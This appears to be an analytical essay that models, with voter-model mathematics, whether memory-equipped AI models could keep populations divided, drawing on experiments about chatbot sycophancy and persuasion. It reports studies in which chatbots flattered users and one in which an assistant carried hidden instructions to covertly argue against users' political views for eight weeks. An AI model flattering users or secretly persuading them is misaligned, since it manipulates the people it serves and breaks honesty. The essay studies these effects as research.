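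People tell a real assistant only some of their opinions. If it relies on those alone, W is the number of opinions a person has given it on a single question. Hardly anyone will tell a chatbot 400 times what she thinks about a street. She might conceivably do so 25 times for a subject she cares about, but with W at 25 the assistant would need to account for a fifth of all her reconsiderations.

A short memory does the opposite of dividing people. With W = 1 the source merely agrees with the present view, which slows consensus but doesn't prevent it. With W = 3 and a small λ, most of a resident's last three opinions came from other residents, so following their majority is much like asking three random people and siding with two of them. If 51% of the town favours closure, such a source gives that answer about 51.5% of the time. The resulting drift is

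drift ≈ λm(1 − m²)/2

which always favours whichever side is ahead. A city of a million with λ = 0.1 would agree after a few hundred updates per person. A source of the same weight that used people's whole history could keep the city divided.

*Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) simulated 100 people whose opinions could drift to any extreme. Runaway polarisation was less common when people had longer memories of their own past statements, because the memories anchored their opinions. This suggests that the effect of memory also depends on the form opinions take, since the same anchoring that keeps two camps apart in the voter model can keep people from becoming more extreme.

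All this assumes that new opinions replace old ones. A saved memory that nobody revises keeps one opinion from one day. It acts like the fixed identity label, except that the town's split fluctuates around whatever it was when the assistant saved the memories. A single outdated entry can have an effect that would otherwise require hundreds of remembered opinions.

How strongly it holds people to a side depends on how often the assistant uses it. Suppose the assistant repeats the saved view in a share q of its answers and agrees with the resident's present view in the rest. In an evenly split town her average opinion then leans towards the saved view by

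λq / (1 − λ + λq)

The rates that Xiang and colleagues measured for DeepSeek, from 16% to 49%, can illustrate q. With λ = 0.2, the resident would hold the saved view between 52% and 55% of the time, compared with 60% if the assistant always repeated it. On these assumptions, the camps would exist but differ only slightly. OpenAI has replaced a static list with a summary that keeps changing, which should reduce the difference further, provided that people tell ChatGPT when they change their minds.

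## Whether users move towards what the assistant says

To allow for users who read an answer and keep their own view, the voter model needs an adoption probability *a*, the chance that a user who disagrees with the assistant's answer holds the assistant's opinion afterwards. De Marzo and colleagues in effect set *a* to 1.

In the voter model, an assistant can change a user's opinion only by contradicting it. The closest experiments are therefore those in which a chatbot argues against the participant, as an assistant would if it kept repeating the resident's March opinion after she had dropped it. Experiments with flattering chatbots test whether agreement pushes people with opposite leanings further apart, an effect the voter model leaves out.

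Neighbours don't always persuade each other either. Suppose a resident consults the assistant in a share κ of her reconsiderations and talks to other people in the rest. Let b be the chance that she adopts the opinion of a person who disagrees with her. If failed attempts to persuade her don't count as updates, the source weight is

λ = κa / (κa + (1 − κ)b)

When a and b are equal, λ equals κ, however stubborn people are. If a resident consults the assistant a fifth of the time, always gives way to neighbours, but gives way to the assistant only one time in five, λ is about 0.048 instead of 0.2. This raises the critical size from 10,000 people to about 78 million.

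### Average shifts and changes of side

Most experiments measure attitudes on a scale and report the average shift, which is not enough to calculate a. Suppose a chatbot tries to persuade 100 people who oppose closing the street. On average, it moves them 10 points towards support on a scale from 0 to 100, where anything above 50 counts as support. If they all went from 30 to 40, nobody changed sides and a = 0. If 25 of them went from 30 to 70 and the rest didn't move, a = 0.25. If they all went from 45 to 55, a = 1.

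Several small shifts can also add up to a change of side if each lasts until the next, but the voter model can't represent this.

### Flattery that brought choices closer together

The largest test of a flattering assistant is the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. About 1,500 Americans each did 10 of 30 decision tasks. The tasks included sharing $3 with a stranger, dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

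Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided straight away, and in others they talked to a chatbot running GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for up to four minutes before deciding. Their opening message, which they could edit, told the chatbot their leaning. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it, and on average it was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks.

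Without a chat, the average choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart. A chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the narrowing was at least marginally significant in 10. Divergence was marginally significant in only one task, in which people stated what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Moral and subjective tasks did not differ reliably from the others.

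In a third condition, the chatbot was instructed to make participants feel confident about their leaning, and the share of its arguments that supported them rose from 62% to 77%. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chat, well within the margin of error. The extra flattery cancelled most of the convergence but did not push people significantly further apart.

In a survey of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82% thought that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. The experts were asked about sycophancy just before they were asked whether choices would converge or diverge, which may have encouraged some of them to expect divergence.

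Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the more flattering version. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

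Users did not prefer the more flattering version either. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that demand will push companies to make chatbots ever more agreeable. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic answers to non-sycophantic ones, whereas this study compared an ordinary amount of flattery with a larger one. Both results make sense if people like some validation and today's assistants already supply about as much as they want.

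Participants also did not seek out the chatbot in the tasks where it brought choices together least. Among people who used AI at least weekly, a chat narrowed the gap by 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 among those who used it less. Heavy users therefore don't appear to be the most misled by flattery.

The most likely reason for the convergence is that the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot mentioned more facts, and less where more of its arguments supported the user's leaning. Longer chats did not bring people closer together, which suggests that extra time to think was not the cause. These patterns within the conversations are correlations, though, and participants partly shaped what the chatbot told them.

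In the voter model, a source that agrees with people's present opinions only slows changes of opinion. Here it brought people closer together, so even a flattering assistant can act partly like a source that gives everyone the same signal. The size of the effect doesn't determine a value of *a*, because closing a fifth of the gap could mean that about one person in ten on each side switched to the other side's typical choice, or that everyone moved a tenth of the way across.

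### Discounting the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple theory of why biased advice need not drive people apart. Two users start with different estimates of the best choice, a distance Δ apart. The chatbot has some imperfect information about the right answer and shifts its message by an amount β towards each user's side. The users expect some flattery. Each subtracts the amount she expects, β̄, and gives what remains a weight w against her own earlier estimate. The distance between them then changes by

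w[2(β − β̄) − Δ]

The factor of 2 appears because the chatbot shifts its messages to the two users in opposite directions. If it flatters them as much as they expect, the first term is zero. Both users then move towards the same information, and the gap between them shrinks by a fraction w. If it flatters them more than they expect, they mistake the excess for evidence, and the gap shrinks less or grows. The weight w is larger when users are unsure of their own estimates, when the chatbot's information is accurate and when the amount of flattery is easy to predict.

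With the experiment's averages, Δ is 1.03 and the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22, so w is about 0.21 if users discounted its flattery correctly. The more flattering version must then have exceeded their expectations by about 0.44 standard deviations, fairly close to the 0.51 above which opinions would have diverged. The theory can also explain why infrequent users converged less, since they may underestimate how much chatbots flatter. The experiment didn't measure what people expected, so it doesn't test this explanation directly.

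In both versions, the chatbot knew which way the user was leaning at that moment. An assistant that relies on an old memory might not. Suppose the resident has turned against closing the street, but the assistant still slants its answers towards closure by β. She expects it to slant them towards her present view, so she reads the answer as more favourable to closure than it looks. If she expects a slant of the same size, her correction adds to the actual slant, and she overestimates the evidence for closure by 2β. The same theory therefore implies that discounting, which protects people from flattery of views they hold, would double the effect of flattery of a view they have abandoned. If she recognises that the slant comes from her old chats, she can correct for it properly.

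The experiment has other limits as a guide to the town. Most tasks were economic choices, often with a little money at stake, and few resembled a political dispute. Participants decided immediately after one short chat with a bot that knew nothing else about them. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may do more to confirm people's choices in matters tied to identity, and cite work by Rathje and colleagues on political attitudes as tentative evidence. Results from one session may also be a poor guide to long-term use of an assistant that knows its user. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people's receptiveness to advice depended on whether the chatbot drew on earlier conversations or on a survey they had filled in.

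### Chatbots that disagreed

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, tested a setup closer to an assistant that repeats a view its user has dropped. They asked 266 Americans for their opinion on one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group then read a statement against their opinion. The other two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side. In one of these groups, GPT-4o also had each participant's personal details, views on related questions and written argument on the topic.

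People's ratings moved by an average of 0.75 points on a five-point scale after they read the statement, 0.87 after the ordinary debate and 0.93 after the personalised one. After adjustment for topic, the debates moved people 0.12 and 0.18 points more than the statement did, but neither difference was significant. The chatbot moved much further, by 1.20 points in the ordinary debate and 1.46 in the personalised one. It usually stayed on the same side but ended up closer to neutral. In both debates, the average distance between human and chatbot fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7.

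Personalisation enlarged both shifts, the human one by 0.06 points and the chatbot's by 0.26 points. The human difference is far smaller than its margin of error, and the chatbot's is also rather uncertain.

The comparison group in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues had also read an AI's argument against their view, so the small differences show only how much a debate adds to a written statement, not that people ignored the chatbot. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a 200-word message alone had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues was also small enough that its results are compatible with an ordinary debate adding almost half a point. They measured movement in either direction, so people whose original views hardened counted the same as people who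 moved towards the chatbot's position.

Their classification of the debates also doesn't give a value for *a*. In 36 of the 166 debates, the gap closed mainly because the human moved, and in another 7 the human moved so far that the two swapped positions. The 36 would include anyone who fully adopted the chatbot's position while the chatbot kept it, along with people who only became less sure.

The assistant's tendency to give way when challenged may matter more for the town. Suppose the resident asks about the street in May and the assistant begins from her old support for closure. It will probably move towards her present view within a few messages, but only if she notices the old view and disputes it. The assistant would then stop acting as an own-history source and agree with her present opinion, so she would have less reason to switch back.

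A chatbot's apparent political identity can change how people feel about each other without changing their position. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue they cared about with GPT-4.1, in conversations of at most four exchanges. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or of the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant's position.

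The two unexpected combinations reduced hostility between the parties. Affective polarisation averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Afterwards, people who had talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party scored 5.3 points lower than those who had talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party. They felt warmer towards the other party and thought its supporters' views were closer to their own. A disagreeing chatbot from people's own party lowered the score by 3.1 points, but mainly because they felt cooler towards their own side.

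None of this changed how extreme people's own positions were. The experiment therefore gives no sign that people adopted a disagreeing chatbot's opinion, and the simplest choice in the voter model is to set a close to zero. But all four groups talked to a chatbot, so the experiment could not have detected a shift common to all of them. Participants had also chosen an issue that mattered to them and had just written down and approved a statement of their position, which probably made them harder to persuade. When 1,627 of them answered again at least four weeks later, almost all the differences had disappeared, but people who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still thought that party's supporters were further from their own view.

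### When the chatbot tries to persuade

Chatbots instructed to persuade have much larger effects. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average, about 707 political issues. Depending on the version, the leading models of the time moved people by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6.

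The researchers personalised the models by giving them people's initial attitudes and reasons, and by training them on personal data, but on average this added only 0.43 points to their persuasive effect. An assistant that remembers a resident's views may therefore be better able to repeat them, but it isn't much better at persuading her.

These averages have the same problem as the 10-point shift in the town. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring *a*. It compared newer models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the first two experiments, the AI moved people by 13.9 points on average. Among those who had opposed the position it argued for, 48% ended up supporting it.

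An average shift of about 14 points went together with nearly half of opponents changing sides. The 48% is probably somewhat too high as a value of a, since some people give a different answer the second time even if nobody has tried to persuade them. The conversations were also unusually intense, typically lasting 14 minutes, with the AI making about 37 checkable claims in each. When the researchers restricted it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the best-prepared debaters.

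Between 24% and 34% of the human persuaders' opponents changed sides, depending on the group, which suggests a value for b. If a resident consults the assistant in a fifth of her reconsiderations, and the assistant and her neighbours each persuade at the rates measured for chatbots and humans, the formula gives a source weight between 0.26 and 0.33, compared with 0.2 if they were equally persuasive. But the human persuaders were strangers sending text messages, and a neighbour she has known for years may influence her more.

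### When persuasion has to fit into ordinary use

An assistant with an outdated memory of the resident's opinion would probably assume in passing that she supports closure when she asks about something else. It would rarely spend 14 minutes arguing for her old opinion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared these two kinds of influence within one group of people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

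Researchers built an assistant resembling commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

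The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question, on a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. On this measure, hidden persuasion moved 1% of people in the intended direction, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation moved 21%.

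The 21% is a second estimate of *a* for a conversation devoted to the subject, and is less than half the 48% in the British experiments. The two are not strictly comparable. The American figure subtracts the change in a control group, which makes it more conservative. It also counts neutral answers as votes against, so a supporter who became neutral counts as changing sides, but an opponent who became neutral does not.

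Hidden persuasion had a small effect partly because it seldom happened. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the group never encountered it. Being in the group made people 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Dividing the 1% effect by 0.51 gives an effect of about 2% for people who received the treatment, with a margin of error that extends to about 7%.

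Rarity explains only part of the difference, because even people who met the hidden arguments moved much less than those who had the open conversation. The sentences about basic income typically came to 54 words in each conversation with hidden arguments, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more opportunities had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their attitudes did not shift more. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect that built up over time. These results are evidence against the idea that many slight nudges add up to a change of side, although few people received many.

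The value of a depends on how the old opinion comes up. If the resident discusses the street with the assistant and it argues for her March position at length, a value between 0.2 and 0.5 seems reasonable. If it only mentions her old view while helping her plan a bus journey, 0.02 is a better guess. With κ = 0.2 and neighbours as persuasive as the human persuaders in the British experiments, an a of 0.02 gives a source weight of about 0.02. The critical size would then exceed the world's population. This comparison favours the neighbours, because it sets the assistant's passing remarks against people who were trying hard to persuade. Neighbours' casual remarks are probably less effective too, but none of these experiments measured them.

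People also noticed the hidden persuasion to some extent, rating the assistant as slightly more biased and being a little less willing to keep using it. A resident whose assistant keeps returning to a view she has given up might respond the same way, which would reduce both a and κ.

### How long the change lasts

In the voter model, a person keeps an adopted opinion until her next update, but the effect of a real conversation starts to fade soon afterwards. Velez and colleagues questioned some participants again later, as did Hackenburg and colleagues in both their studies. The first row below comes from a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably.

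| Who tried to persuade, and on what | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted assistant, on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| GPT-4o, on political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Newer AI models, on political issues | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders, on political issues | 5–10 months | 5% |

The newer models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. If the change in attitudes had kept fading at the first month's rate, almost nothing would have remained after ten months, the typical interval in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. So a small part of the change may last, although the rows come from different experiments with different models. The follow-ups report averages, so it is unclear how many of the 48% who changed sides had changed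 back.

How much the fading matters depends on how often people reconsider. If the town argues about the street every week, a resident will update her opinion again within a few days, while most of the assistant's effect remains. If she thinks about a subject only once a year, the effect will have largely disappeared before she talks to anyone else. In that case, a value of *a* measured straight after a chat is much too high.

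The fading also raises a problem for the voter model. People in it have no memory, so a resident returns to an old opinion only if somebody else, or the source, supplies it. The follow-ups suggest that people often drift back without such help, whether a chatbot or a human persuaded them. Each person may therefore have something like an own-history source in her own head. If so, the town could have lasting camps without any assistant, and an assistant that repeats her old opinions would only add to an existing pull. The experiments can't settle this, because they don't show whether people returned to their old views by themselves or because friends and the news changed their minds again.

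## How much weight assistants have against other people, and in how large a group

The formula for the critical size N_c gives the largest group that can still agree when a source has weight λ. For a real town, the number of residents is much easier to find out than the weight of their assistants, so it helps to solve the formula for λ instead. The result is the weight an own-history source needs to keep a group of a given size divided.

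### The weight that divides a group

For weights below one half, N = (1 − λ)²/λ⁶. Taking the square root of both sides and rearranging gives

λ³ = (1 − λ)/√N

Since λ appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve this is by repeated guessing. For a million people, √N is 1,000. A first guess of λ = 0.1 makes the right-hand side 0.0009, and the cube root of that is 0.0965. Putting 0.0965 back in gives 0.0967, and further rounds hardly change it. A million people therefore stay divided if the source accounts for more than about 9.7% of their updates. (Groups of fewer than 16 need the other formula, N = 1/λ⁴. Ten people stay divided above 56%.)

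The times in this table assume that everyone reconsiders once a week and that the group starts evenly split.

| People in the group | Weight above which they stay divided | Time for camps to form at that weight | Time to agree with no source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 37% | 7 weeks | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 28% | 12 weeks | 13 years |
| 10,000 | 20% | 25 weeks | 130 years |
| 1 million | 9.7% | 2 years | 13,000 years |
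| 1 billion | 3.1% | 20 years | 13 million years |

When the population grows a thousandfold, the threshold falls only to about a third of its previous value. The last three rows are extrapolations. With the faster early growth that Iannelli and colleagues found, the thresholds rise to roughly 12% for a million people and 5% for a billion.

### How often people ask assistants about politics

Few people get their news from chatbots, but the number is rising quickly. In August 2026, 15% of American adults did so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). 3% did so often, 65% never did, and 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports similar figures worldwide, with 10% using chatbots for news each week, up from 7%, and 1% calling them their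 main source.

Even fewer people use chatbots for elections. About half of American adults use chatbots, but in October 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, only 8% were using them for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million actual conversations from three public collections. Politics came up in 3.3% of conversations on a ChatGPT service whose users had agreed to release their data, 3.9% on a site for comparing models, and 18.7% of those that people had made public through share links. The last figure depends on which chats people chose to share. The study's broad definition of politics included questions about how a state benefit works. On the ChatGPT service, elections and voting made up less than 5% of the political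 conversations.

Combined with figures for total use, these shares give an upper limit on political conversations per user. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week, according to OpenAI figures that Zu quotes. That is 26 messages per user. *AI at work* (Gupta, 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and about 2.5 billion prompts a day by March 2026, which is about 19 prompts per user per week. Every conversation contains at least one message, so if 3.3% to 3.9% of conversations are political, the average user has at most 0.6 to 1.0 political conversations a week, and probably a good deal fewer. *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 51% of American adults don't use chatbots at all, so the average per adult is about half the average per user.

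Most of these conversations reveal little about the user's opinions. In Zu's data, 64.7% of political messages asked for information, and only 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument. If one political conversation in ten contains an opinion, an assistant receives at most about five political opinions a year from an average user. At that rate, an own-history source at λ = 0.2 would take five years or more to collect the minimum 25 opinions it needs on one question, even if all the user's political opinions were about that question.

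People express more opinions at some times than at others. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, American users' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while messages from other countries showed no comparable change. An assistant's memory may therefore overrepresent opinions from heated moments.

Many more people see AI answers in search results without opening a chatbot. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reported that 77% of American adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reported that 57% of people surveyed in several countries had seen or used one in the past week. To the extent that these summaries depend on the search terms and not on who is searching, they give everyone the same signal, so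 counting them as part of a source that repeats each user's own past stances would exaggerate that source's weight.

### From usage to a source weight

The weight λ depends on κ, the share of times a resident consults the assistant when she reconsiders her stance. No survey measures κ, but three rough methods give a plausible range.

A low estimate of assistants' weight is 0.01, since 1% of people call chatbots their main or preferred source of news. Comparing audiences gives a higher estimate. In a survey by Verasight, *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 19% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with about 75% each for news websites, search engines and social media. Chatbots account for 8% of all the answers naming one of these four channels. Worldwide, The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls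 to record low* (2026) gives 54% for social media and video networks, 52% for television, 51% for news websites and 10% for chatbots, which makes the chatbots' share 6%. This method gives someone who occasionally asks a chatbot about the news as much weight as someone who watches television news every evening, so 8% is probably too high.

The third method uses the conversation counts. If an adult averages at most half a political conversation a week with an assistant and ten with other people, κ is at most about 5%. The figure of ten is a guess, but this method compares the assistant with other people, as the voter model requires, whereas the audience figures compare it with other media.

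The remaining quantities are the adoption probabilities, a for the assistant and b for another person. The persuasion experiments suggest that a is between 0.02 and 0.48, depending on how the subject comes up, and that b is about 0.3. Putting these into λ = κa/(κa + (1 − κ)b) gives the following weights.

| Situation | κ | a | λ | Critical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old view comes up in passing | 1% | 0.02 | 0.07% | far above the world's population |
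| Moderate use, real discussions | 3% | 0.2 | 2% | 14 billion |
| Frequent use, very persuasive assistant | 8% | 0.48 | 12% | 230,000 |
| A group made up only of heavy users | 20% | 0.48 | 29% | 940 |

The first three rows are guesses about a whole population. The fourth describes an unusual group, such as an online community of AI enthusiasts. All four assume that every answer repeats the user's old view, which is much more repetition than any test of assistants has found.

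The range for a whole population is wide, from 0.07% to 12%, but a town of 1,000 or 10,000 people is below the threshold in all three cases, so an own-history source would help its residents agree. A large city or a country could be above the threshold, but only towards the top of the range.

Within that range, modest changes in the assumptions have large effects on the critical size. The value of 0.3 for b comes from people who were trying hard to persuade. If ordinary neighbours succeed one time in ten, the middle estimate of λ rises from 2% to 5.8%, and the critical size falls from 14 billion to 23 million. The share of people who get news from chatbots has recently risen by about half each year. If λ instead grew at that rate for two years, the middle estimate of the critical size would fall to about 100 million.

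These weights also allow only nearly even splits to last. In a well-mixed population, the larger camp can have at most 51% at λ = 2% and 57% at λ = 12%. If opinion on the street stays at 60 to 40 for years, assistants of this kind are not enough to explain it.

A minority of residents could have assistants with far more influence than average. A heavy user with λ = 29% would keep her lean until more than 70% of the town was against her. But the Reuters Institute found that the most intensive news consumers are the most likely to use chatbots for news (18%, compared with 7% of those who get news once a day). These people presumably also talk about politics more with their friends, so κ may not be especially high for them.

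### Which group counts

The town's census population may not be the right value for N. A resident talks mostly to her family, her colleagues and a few friends, each of whom has a slightly different circle, whereas the formula assumes she is equally likely to copy anyone in town.

If the circles were completely separate and had 150 members each, an own-history source would need a weight of 37% to divide one of them. Below that weight, the members of each circle would come to agree, but about half the circles would settle on each side, so the town would stay divided even without an assistant. Real circles overlap and opinions pass between them, so the effective group is larger than one circle but harder to define than a whole town.

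De Marzo and colleagues solved their model only for the complete graph, but a rough extension of their argument shows what circles would add.

Suppose that everyone in a small circle has a long record of opposing closure, and let x be the circle's average opinion at present. When a member copies another person, it is someone in the circle with probability h. Otherwise it is an outsider, and outsiders' average opinion is m. The source always gives −1. The average then settles where

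x = (1 − λ)[hx + (1 − h)m] − λ

The members' records keep growing against closure as long as x is negative, which requires

m < λ / [(1 − λ)(1 − h)]

With h = 0, this is the critical magnetisation for a well-mixed town. If nine in ten contacts stay inside the circle, the limit is ten times as high. At λ = 2%, an outside majority must then reach 60% to wear down the circle's records, compared with 51% in a well-mixed town. At λ = 10%, no outside majority is large enough.

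If λ = 0, the equation gives x = m. Conversations within the circle slow its movement towards the outside view but don't stop it. So a tightly knit circle and an own-history source reinforce each other, and a source too weak to divide a well-mixed town might preserve a division between circles.

This calculation uses only averages, but in a circle of fifteen people, a run of chance encounters could easily change everyone's mind. It also starts with a circle whose records already agree, so it shows when a camp can survive but not how often one would form. Still, it suggests that the thresholds for well-mixed groups are too high for real societies, where people mostly talk to those they know.

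### What to look for on a human timescale

Without any assistant, a million people would need 13,000 years to agree, so a country's failure to reach consensus is not evidence that a source is repeating people's own past stances to them.

With λ = 0.05 and one update a week, such a source would separate people's records after about 400 weeks, or eight years. Lasting camps would then form in a country of more than 58 million people, but a city of a million would reach agreement.

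Deployed assistants haven't had that long. ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past chats only since April 2025, about 86 weeks. Camps could have formed in that time only at weights above about 11%, close to the top of the estimated range. This assumes people reconsider once a week, but they may do so more or less often. 400 updates would take just over a year if people reconsidered daily, as they might during a referendum campaign, and 400 years if they thought about the question once a year.

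A better sign of a source that repeats people's past stances is that individuals switch sides less often, but the difference is tiny when the source's weight, λ, is small. In an evenly split population, lasting camps lower the chance that two answers a person gives far apart in time will disagree only from 1/2 to (1 − λ²)/2. To detect this at two standard errors by asking people twice, a survey needs about 4/λ⁴ respondents, which is 19,000 at λ = 0.12 and 640,000 at λ = 0.05. Asking each person twenty times provides 190 pairs of answers per person and reduces the number of respondents needed at λ = 0.05 to about 3,400.

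Real people already hold their opinions much more firmly than the model's voters do, for reasons unrelated to AI. A useful study would therefore have to randomly assign people to assistants with or without memory and compare how often each group changes sides. It would also need long gaps between questions, to rule out the short-lived effect of an assistant that merely agrees with people's current views.

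### How well voter models fit elections

Estimates of λ and N are only as useful as the model they go into. *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known attempt to compare the voter model with real votes. In its version of the model, people live in American counties, meet others according to commuting patterns, and copy one another with some random noise. The model reproduces how widely counties' vote shares vary around the average in presidential elections, and how the similarity between counties declines with the logarithm of the distance between them.

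This is also a test on a fairly realistic contact network, but it concerns places, and a model can reproduce the pattern across counties without describing how any individual changes her mind. *Social Influence with Recurrent Mobility with multiple options* (2018) also found a mathematical flaw in the commuting model, which can behave impossibly when a party's vote share is close to 0 or 1. The model is therefore least reliable near consensus, where the question about thresholds arises.

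Kononovicius and colleagues note that the noisy voter model fits parties' vote shares well, but this fit leaves much undetermined. In a very large population, the model predicts a Beta distribution whose shape depends only on how often people change their minds privately compared with how often they copy others.

A good fit therefore doesn't reveal the size of the group. Suppose a party averages 50% across districts, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The corresponding Beta distribution has both parameters equal to 12, so the share of private decisions is 24/(N + 24). If N is a million, only 24 decisions in a million are private, which is hard to believe. If one in ten is private, N is 216. The same vote shares are compatible with a huge population whose members almost never decide privately and with groups of about two hundred people who often do. The second reading seems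 more natural, and it would put the relevant N much closer to the size of a circle of acquaintances than to that of an electorate.

Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, describe a persistent "validation gap" between theoretical models of online behaviour and observations. The gap is particularly wide for assistants that repeat a user's past stances, because they affect individuals and election results give only totals. For example, *Mean Field Voter Model of Election to the House of Representatives* (2017) divides Japanese voters into fixed supporters of a party and floating voters who copy others, and estimates the size of each group from vote shares. In such data, a voter whose assistant kept steering her back to the same party could look like a fixed supporter. Telling the two apart would require records of how the same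 people voted, or said they would vote, before and after they began using an assistant.

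## Assistants that partly echo the user and partly answer everyone alike

So far, the source weights for real towns are based on assuming that every answer repeats the user's old view. A real assistant might use a resident's earlier chats in one answer about the street, then give her the same reply as everyone else in the next. Even a small share of these common answers breaks up the camps that would last if every answer repeated the user's view.

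### How much echo the camps need

Let the echo share σ be the fraction of an assistant's answers on a question that repeat the user's past majority opinion. The remaining answers are the same for every user, for example that the street should close. De Marzo and colleagues' reasoning extends to this mixture when the population and c are both large, although they did not analyse it.

A resident whose record favours closure hears +1 from the assistant every time. One whose record opposes it hears −1 with probability σ and +1 otherwise, which averages 1 − 2σ. Including what they copy from other people, their average opinions after an update are

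v₊ = (1 − λ)m + λ for people whose records favour the common answer

v₋ = (1 − λ)m + λ(1 − 2σ) for people whose records oppose it

If p is the share of residents in the first group, m settles where it equals the average of v₊ and v₋, weighted by p and 1 − p. This gives

m = 1 − 2σ(1 − p)

The value at which m settles does not depend on the source weight λ. Copying between residents adds no drift, so a small λ only makes m settle more slowly. With half the records on each side and σ = 0.8, m is 0.2, so 60% of the town favours closure at any given moment.

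The opposing camp lasts only if its records keep growing in its own direction, which requires v₋ to be negative. Substituting for m gives

σ > 1 / (2[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − p)])

and for an even split of records this becomes

σ > 1 / (1 + λ)

The assistant must therefore repeat old views in at least 95% of its answers at λ = 0.05, 91% at λ = 0.1 and 77% at λ = 0.3.

The requirement is so strict because other people pass the common answer on. With λ = 0.05 and σ = 0.9, an opponent of closure hears the common answer from her own assistant in one update out of 200 and her old view in nine, so on balance the assistant pulls her towards opposition by 0.04 per update. But 55% of the town now favours closure, and in the other 95% of her updates she copies a random neighbour, which pulls her towards closure by 0.095. The net pull of 0.055 towards closure would erase a record of −20 in about 360 updates.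 If she listened only to her assistant, any echo share above one half would keep her opposed.

The condition does not depend on population size. At λ = 0.05, a country of 100 million is above the critical size for an assistant that only repeats each user's own past stances, so its opinion camps would last. If the assistant instead gave everyone the same answer one time in ten, the country would come to agree on that answer.

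Both camps have a better chance of lasting if most people's records oppose the common answer, because the majority and the common answer then push in opposite directions. With 60% of records opposed and λ = 0.1, both camps last if σ is between about 78% and 93%. Below that range the opponents come to adopt the common answer, and above it the supporters join the opposing majority. If σ is below 50%, no opposing camp lasts, even if it starts with nearly the whole town.

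All this applies to camps that already exist. In a town where nobody has a record yet, the common answer moves opinion toward it from the start, so fewer than half of the records end up opposing it and the required echo share is even higher.

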